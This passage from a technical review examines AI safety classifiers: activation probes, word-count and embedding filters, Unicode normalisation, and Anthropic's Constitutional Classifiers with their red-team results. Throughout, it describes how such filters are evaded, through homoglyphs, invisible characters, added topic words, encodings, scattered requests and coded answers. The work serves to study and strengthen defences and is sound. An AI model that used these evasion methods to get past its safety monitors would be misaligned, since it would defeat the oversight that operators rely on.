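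Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the language models contained more information than the probes used. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered 96.5 to 100 percent correctly on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers did not ask about the altered prompts or XSTest, which would have been harder. A model may also compute its answer only after it has processed the question, too late for a probe at the end of the original prompt to detect it.

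### Probes trained on broader data

*When Benchmarks Lie* trained probes on many collections at once, holding out one at a time. Wang and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the results are roughly comparable.

| Training data for the probe | AdvBench, caught | HarmBench, caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% |
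| All collections in *When Benchmarks Lie* except the one tested | 90.8% | 42.8% |

The two studies also used different classifiers and prompt formats, but those differences are unlikely to account for a 49-point gain on AdvBench. For comparison, when Wang and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only the layer, detection on AdvBench ranged from 23 to 42 percent.

Some of the gain came from training on a dataset similar to the test set. When AdvBench was the test set, HarmBench remained in the training data, and the two produce similar activations. Holding out both together lowered detection of harmful requests from 71 to 45 percent. A probe would probably detect no more than 45 percent of harmful requests of a new kind, and perhaps fewer.

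Broad training data did not remove the dependence on source. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection with 89 percent accuracy from raw activations and 97 percent from sparse autoencoder features. The study then removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the source. Average detection accuracy on unseen collections fell by 1.75 points, whereas it should have risen if those directions had carried only surface cues. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one collection of injections and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that information about source and information about harm partly overlap.

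Six other attempts to reduce the dependence, such as giving small collections more weight, changed average accuracy by one point or less. The study also identified 14 autoencoder features that seemed to depend on particular collections, but removing them lowered ROC-AUC by only 0.1 points. The study therefore doesn't attribute the poor results on unseen collections to these features. Other features can carry the same cue, so deleting the ones an operator finds may have little effect.

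It may be easier to remove cues before training. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted probes that recognise conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences. When they asked GPT-4o for training examples, particular words revealed the label. They then had GPT-4o invent varied situations first and write several messages for each, in different tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier on these messages and discarded examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" largely determined its prediction.

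The resulting probes worked about as well on outside data as medium-sized language models trained or prompted for the task. But at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of the serious cases, compared with 55 percent for the best language model. Adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its results, which again suggests that the training data matters. This task differs from detecting harm, since a frightened patient's question is serious but harmless.

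### A word-count detector that learned a style

Word-count classifiers also learn surface cues from their training data. The TF-IDF detector in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* judges whether a chatbot's answer shows that a jailbreak succeeded. None of the 50 features that count most strongly towards a jailbreak names anything harmful. About a third are phrases typical of instructions, such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". The features that count against a jailbreak include words typical of refusals, such as "unfortunately", and of essays, such as "therefore" and "references". One heavily weighted feature, "url_0", is probably left over from data processing.

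These weights explain some of the detector's mistakes. It flagged a polite refusal that offered a list of support resources, apparently because the list began with "here are". It can also miss harmful answers written as a story or description.

The study has little evidence for calling the detector a style classifier. In the two main tests, only 16 and 4 answers counted as successful jailbreaks. Only three of the 16 and one of the four contained any of the typical phrases, so style was a poor guide even to the examples the detector was meant to find. The labels may also have encouraged the cue, because automatic rules assigned them and one rule checked for answers that were harmful or resembled instructions. A detector trained on those labels would learn to detect instructions even if it worked perfectly.

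Guard models can pick up a similar cue despite their dense representations. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines guard models that treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that an answer is safe, even when the rest is harmful.

### Topic words in an export-control filter

Embedding classifiers can have surface cues comparable to the words that spammers once added to get past filters based on word counts. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi describe a filter they built for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export rules. The filter is supposed to refuse all other questions, partly to stop people from using an expensive language model for free. The surface cue is the vocabulary of export control, which tends to occur in relevant questions but doesn't make a question relevant.

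They trained two filters on the embeddings of 86 relevant and 86 irrelevant questions. One was a linear SVM. The other averaged the embeddings of the relevant questions to get a central point, or centroid, C. It refused any question q for which

cos(q, C) < T

where T was the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the training questions. To test the filters, the researchers put one to five random export-control terms in front of irrelevant questions. The table shows the percentage of 336 such questions that each filter still refused.

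| Embedding model | SVM, one term | SVM, five terms | Centroid, one term | Centroid, five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE based on Gemma 2 | 98 | 51 | 99 | 100 |
| Multilingual E5 | 98 | 68 | 55 | 9 |
| BGE-M3 | 97 | 70 | 71 | 29 |
| Japanese BERT | 96 | 64 | 71 | 58 |
| Japanese–English Sentence-BERT | 89 | 57 | 78 | 20 |

In tests by Rzepka and colleagues, the centroid filter was more robust than the SVM with only one of five embedding models, the one based on Gemma 2. With each of the other four, the SVM refused more of the altered questions, and with multilingual E5 the centroid filter let nearly all of them through after five terms were added. Rzepka and colleagues still conclude that the centroid is more robust, because a random list of terms moves a question away from the tight cluster of genuine ones.

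Even the 100 percent figure is hard to interpret, because the study gives no refusal rate for relevant questions, and a filter that refused everything would score just as well. All 86 relevant questions went into training, so none remained for a separate test. The researchers suggest adding altered questions to the SVM's training data, much as spam filters learned from messages with added words, but have not yet tried it. They also did not test a word-count filter, so the results show that embeddings can be vulnerable to topic words, but not whether they are more or less vulnerable than word counts.

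### What a different representation changes

To find out what a dense representation contributes, researchers have to remove the easy cues from the training data and then compare both kinds of classifier. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) does this with XSTest, where the same alarming words occur in safe and unsafe prompts. Tsatsos trained some logistic regressions on activations from four language models and others on TF-IDF features of words and character sequences. Each test used a type of prompt absent from training, together with its unsafe counterparts.

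The probes had a ROC-AUC 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters. Even when the training data made individual words a poor guide, the activations contained useful information that the character counts lacked. But the training set had only 450 prompts, and a text-only classifier has little chance of learning the right weights for words that are absent from its training data.

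The advantage was less reliable on prompts from other sources. Tsatsos tested the same classifiers on 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not, 655 toxic OR-Bench prompts, and 500 Alpaca prompts. The probes led by 0.03 to 0.20 in ROC-AUC, depending on the model, but they also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the prompts that only sounded harmful. Training on matched pairs therefore didn't stop the probes from responding to the appearance of harm, at least with so few examples.

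Researchers can also change the activations while keeping the training prompts the same. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) did this with prompted probes like the ones Tillman and Mossing tested, using an instruction to classify each prompt as malicious or benign. They tested three language models, holding out one collection at a time. Average ROC-AUC on unseen collections rose by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, which had little room to improve. On HarmBench, the Llama probe's ROC-AUC rose from 81 to 91 out of 100.

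The instruction worked almost as well when it named the two classes only "A" and "B", so the gain doesn't depend on telling the model to look for malice. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. Asking the model to classify a prompt may simply make differences between prompts easier for a linear classifier to use.

Changing the representation affects which distinctions a classifier can learn. Activations can help separate two uses of "kill" that a count of single words treats alike, and they can carry information about words that never appeared in the classifier's training examples. Whether the classifier uses that information depends on its training data. If all the harmful examples are questions and all the harmless ones are instructions, the labels fit sentence type as well as they fit harm, whether the classifier uses word counts, embeddings or activations.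 Replacing a TF-IDF filter with a probe trained on the same examples may catch more harmful requests with unfamiliar wording, but the probe can still block harmless requests because they resemble the harmful training examples. Correcting this requires adding harmless examples that contain alarming words or sentence patterns common in the harmful ones, and harmful examples in ordinary language.

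## Normalising text and combining classifiers

Operators can repair some altered texts by normalising them before a classifier scores them, and they can add a second classifier to catch what the first one misses. However, normalisation sometimes damages ordinary text, and a second classifier takes more computation or blocks more harmless messages, depending on how the operator connects the two.

### Six normalisation steps

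A filter can normalise a copy of the message and leave the original for the chatbot, so any damage from normalising affects only the filter's score. The table lists six normalisation steps, roughly in the order a filter would apply them.

| Step | What it restores | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode compatibility forms (NFKC) | Full-width "ｐｉｌｌｓ" becomes "pills" | "2⁵" becomes "25" |
| Removing invisible characters | "pills" with a hidden character inside becomes one word again | The Persian for "a letter" becomes "names of" |
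| Mapping look-alike letters | "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" becomes all Latin | The Russian word "сор" (litter) becomes "cop" |
| Spacing repair | "p i l l s" becomes "pills" | "J R R Tolkien" becomes "JRR Tolkien" |
| Spelling correction | "pilks" becomes "pills" | The surname "Lauder" becomes "launder" |
| Decoding | An encoded message becomes readable | A product code becomes random characters |

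NFKC breaks each character into simpler equivalents, puts accents in a standard order, and recombines letters and accents where a single character exists for them. It also turns ligatures, circled numbers and bold mathematical letters into plain ones. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying it blindly, because it can remove distinctions that matter. For example, it changes "2¼ cups" in a recipe to "21/4 cups". NFKC does not change plain English letters, digits and punctuation, so it can't repair a misspelling or a digit used in place of a letter.

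Some languages, unlike English, need invisible characters to display certain words correctly. The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka looks wrong without one, and so does the Malayalam word for "eyewitness". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a standard for checking names and other identifiers, advises systems that accept these characters to allow them only where they change how neighbouring letters appear. A content filter could follow the same rule and delete them everywhere else.

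NFKC does not change a Cyrillic "а" because it is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. To match the two, a filter needs Unicode's confusables data, a file that maps thousands of characters to the ones they resemble. The standard procedure separates accents from letters, removes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its counterpart in the file, and separates accents again. The result is the string's skeleton, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons match.

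In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the software developer paultendo counted about 1,400 characters that the confusables data map to a single Latin letter or digit. NFKC converts 797 of them, but it converts 31 of those to a different character than the confusables data do. For example, the long s of old printed books becomes "s" under NFKC but "f" in the confusables data, because it looks like an "f". Running NFKC first avoids such conflicts. The other 605 characters pass through NFKC unchanged, so a filter that relies on NFKC alone misses them.

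Skeletons are useful for comparing strings but make poor input for a classifier trained on ordinary spelling. In a skeleton, the digit 1 becomes a lowercase "l" and "m" becomes "rn", so "medication" becomes "rnedication", and "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern". In *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo describes a project that dropped the "m" rule to reduce false positives.

The mapping also garbles Russian, since many Cyrillic letters resemble Latin ones. A filter can reduce this problem by converting only words that mix alphabets, but it then misses a word like "scope" spelled entirely with Cyrillic letters. A service with Russian users could score both the original and the converted text and use the higher score, but this would require a second pass and produce some extra false positives.

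Spacing repair involves more guesswork. A filter can join any run of single letters, but initials and lists of program variables look the same. If a sender has removed all the spaces, "nowhere" might be one word or two. A program that finds word boundaries with an English word list will also break up German compounds and unfamiliar names.

Spelling correction does the most harm to names and code, which contain many correct strings that aren't in any dictionary. It can also introduce a suspicious word, for example by changing "Lauder" to "launder" in a question about Estée Lauder cosmetics.

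Decoding can restore the whole message, but only if the filter includes the right decoder. The filter must also choose what to decode, because ordinary text can be valid encoded text. Any four-letter English word is valid Base64, a common way of writing files as text, and decodes to three meaningless bytes. Keeping a decoded version only if it resembles language avoids most of this noise. A language model can decode more flexibly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used one to rewrite encoded answers in plain English before grading them for harm. Doing this for every message would take about as much computation as running a guard model.

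### Normalisation that deletes words

Before computing each prompt's TF-IDF vector, Rao and colleagues convert the text to lowercase, replace emoji with their names, remove punctuation, split the text into tokens, keep only alphabetic tokens, drop English stop words, and then reduce each remaining word to its dictionary form.

The emoji step preserves information by converting a pill emoji to the word "pill", which the filter can count. But the fifth step deletes any token that contains a digit, so it reduces "Order cheap p1lls" to "order" and "cheap".

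Deleting words that contain digits during preprocessing doesn't change the score if the spelling is unfamiliar, because the classifier has no weight for it. But it prevents retraining from giving "p1lls" a weight, however often spammers use it, and it stops character trigrams from matching the intact part of the word. It also removes ordinary terms such as "B12" and "MP3".

None of the seven steps converts look-alike letters. Python's standard test counts Cyrillic letters as alphabetic, so if the program uses that test, a word with a Cyrillic look-alike in it passes the fifth step but matches nothing in the vocabulary. Another stage of the pipeline checks prompts for invisible and look-alike characters and can block a prompt by itself, so it may catch some of what the TF-IDF stage misses.

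### Training on altered copies

Developers can also add altered copies of their training examples, each with the same label as its original. A classifier that counts whole words learns slowly from these copies because it has to learn each altered spelling as a separate word. For example, there are 125 ways to replace one letter of "pills" with another, and 6,250 ways to replace two.

Character n-grams and encoders need fewer altered copies, because different misspellings share parts. But training directly reduces errors only on the changes it includes. If every altered copy is a misspelling, the model isn't trained to move the embedding of a French translation closer to that of the English original, so any benefit for translations would be a side effect.

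Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned language models as filters. To create the training data, they had a language model write harmful and harmless examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They then added translations, paraphrases, known jailbreak formats and combinations of these. Adding more kinds of change generally made the filters more robust.

They also built a test of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used only changes absent from training. With the filters, the system refused 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for the chatbot alone. Broad training can therefore help with unfamiliar changes. The filters for incoming prompts still did better on familiar changes than on new ones, but the gap was smaller for larger models.

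The 95 percent figure may be somewhat optimistic. All the attempts concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test varied the form of the requests much more than their subject. The researchers also chose the filters' thresholds to maximise detection on a collection of jailbreaks that seems to have included the test prompts.

The training data for an earlier version contained altered examples of both harmful and harmless texts, so the classifier was less likely to treat the alteration itself as a sign of harm. Sharma and colleagues made one exception, training the input filter to block attempts to set up a secret code with the chatbot, which probably blocks some harmless puzzles as well.

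### Two ways to connect two filters

Suppose a cheap filter catches 90 percent of harmful texts and flags 5 percent of harmless ones, while a better filter catches 95 percent and flags 1 percent but costs 20 times as much to run. The operator can send the second filter only the texts that the first one flags, and block a text only if both flag it. Or both filters can check every text, and either can block it. If r₁ and r₂ are the filters' detection rates and their errors are independent, then:

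both must flag: r₁ × r₂

either can block: 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

These figures are illustrative. They assume that obfuscation cuts the first filter's detection rate to 30 percent and doesn't affect the second.

| Arrangement | Harmful texts caught | Caught after obfuscation | Harmless texts flagged | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second filter alone | 95% | 95% | 1% | 20 |
| Second filter checks only flagged texts | 85.5% | 28.5% | 0.05% | 2 |
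| Either filter can block | 99.5% | 96.5% | 5.95% | 21 |

When the second filter checks only flagged texts, the pair cannot catch more than the first filter does alone. Even a perfect second filter would raise the catch rate only from 28.5 to 30 percent. Assuming independence makes little difference here, because the true rate must lie between 25 and 30 percent however the errors overlap. If either filter can block a text on its own, the combined rate must lie between 95 and 100 percent.

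False positives add up when any stage of a pipeline can block a prompt, as in Rao and colleagues' design. In their tests, the TF-IDF filter blocked 13 percent of harmless prompts and the two ready-made classifiers together blocked 5.5 percent. Running all of these filters would therefore block between 13 and 18.5 percent of harmless prompts, depending on how much their errors overlap.

An operator who wants the arrangement that uses less computation can lower the first filter's threshold, because a false positive there only adds a second check and doesn't block anyone. If the first filter flagged 20 percent of harmless texts, average computation would rise from 2 to 5 units, still a quarter of what the second filter uses alone. But a lower threshold won't help a word-count filter separate harmful messages from harmless ones if neither contains any words in its vocabulary.

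### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built a system with one filter for the user's prompt and another for the chatbot's answer, and either can block the exchange. The output filter estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway through.

The researchers invited outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak of an early version, which is a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a forbidden area. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody got all ten target questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the filters were so strict that they would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7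 percent to the cost of running the chatbot.

The researchers also replayed a random sample of the testers' prompts with different parts of the system switched on. The attacks succeeded 14 percent of the time against the chatbot alone, 2 percent with the input filter and 0.5 percent with both the input and output filters. The output filter stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input filter.

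The two main strategies in the most successful reports were rewording harmful questions to sound innocent and eliciting very long answers, which scored well because they covered so much material. Sharma and colleagues argue that both mostly exploited the grading and produced less useful information than the scores suggested. They may be right about these reports, but their argument also shows how hard it is to test filters against paraphrase, since a thorough rewording can change the question's meaning.

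### Reusing the chatbot's activations

In further Anthropic research in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of a separate filter model. Their paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, puts the cost of filtering one Claude model's prompts with a smaller one at about 25 percent. They built cheaper classifiers from activations the chatbot already computes, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons.

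One probe averaged the activations of all tokens and did worse than even the smallest separate filter. In a long prompt, the harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones, much as neutral words dilute a scaled word-count vector. A second probe scored each token separately and kept a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. If sₜ is the score of token t:

aₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × aₜ₋₁

The final score is the highest value of the running average aₜ in the prompt. Suppose five consecutive harmful tokens in a 100-token prompt score 0.9 and the others score 0.05. The plain average is 0.09, but the running average reaches 0.87 by the fifth harmful token. This probe performed at least as well as a separate filter that used 2 percent as much compute as the chatbot, and it added almost no computation. Retraining a copy of the chatbot's last layer worked better still, slightly beating a separate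 filter that used 25 percent as much compute as the chatbot.

Cunningham and colleagues also used these classifiers to screen prompts for a full-sized filter. They calculated the cost as:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. The best pairs cost less than a tenth as much as the large filter alone, with little loss of accuracy. Some pairs even did slightly better, probably because the two stages made different errors and the first stage removed more false positives than real attacks.

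These results may not hold against a determined attacker. The test included prompts written to get past other filters, but none written to get past these. The researchers warn that if an attacker can make the weak first stage confident that a prompt is safe, the stronger model never checks it.

### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage system against people trying to defeat it. The researchers began with two weaknesses in the earlier design. Testers had hidden requests by scattering the parts through harmless text, and had asked for answers in coded language that looked innocent when read without the prompt. Such disguises also made the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one disguise and 32 percent with another.

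The researchers replaced the separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. This made coded answers easier to detect but required half again as much computation. They then added a smaller model to screen the traffic first, and it passed about a tenth of it to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe on the chatbot's activations replaces the smaller model.

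The probe has to score an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may start with a perfectly harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe to flag that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens. They then weight the training loss at each position t by

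wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σ e^(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at position t, the sum runs over all positions s, and they set τ to 1. If a harmless opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 2, the opening gets 0.2 percent of the weight and the later passage 99.8 percent. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no cost.

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system runs a fine-tuned language model as a second stage and combines the two scores:

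final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second-stage score

The study compares four systems and gives their costs relative to the older design, which is set at 100. A serious weakness means an attack that got more than five of the eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
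|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well supported. During a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges on for further checking, and the system would have refused fewer than one in a hundred of those. The study compares the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but most of that improvement came before the new design. The older design already refused only 0.073 percent in this comparison.

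The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker. At the rate found for the two language models in sequence, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about half the time. The evidence for the newer designs as a group is stronger. Together they had eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older design's rate. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the main programme found some for the version with two language models.

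A screening probe is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing. The probe and a separate language model agreed less than two separate language models did, and averaging the probe's score with a language model's gave the best detection. It is therefore more reasonable to treat a probe and a language model as independent than two language models trained on the same data. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate language models did, so it may respond partly to the topic.

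### Word counts compressed to three numbers

The security company Trend Micro has published a much smaller design that starts from word counts. Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul, in *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, first tried to detect prompt injections using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Injections and ordinary prompts had nearly the same range of perplexity, because an attack can be written in natural sentences.

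They then computed TF-IDF vectors and trained an autoencoder on them. Unlike the sparse autoencoders described earlier, this network compresses each vector to three numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original from them. They used principal component analysis to reduce the three numbers to two, then classified the result with logistic regression, which achieved an F1 score of about 0.96.

This account comes from a vendor that presents the method as suitable for its own products, and the test used a single collection of attacks. Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul say the attacks may have lacked variety and the result may not carry over to other applications. They report no results for a logistic regression trained directly on the TF-IDF vectors, so it is unclear from the score whether the autoencoder improved detection.

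The three numbers form a dense vector, but the autoencoder computes them from word counts alone, so out-of-vocabulary words still have no effect. At most, the autoencoder might learn which known words often occur in the same prompts.
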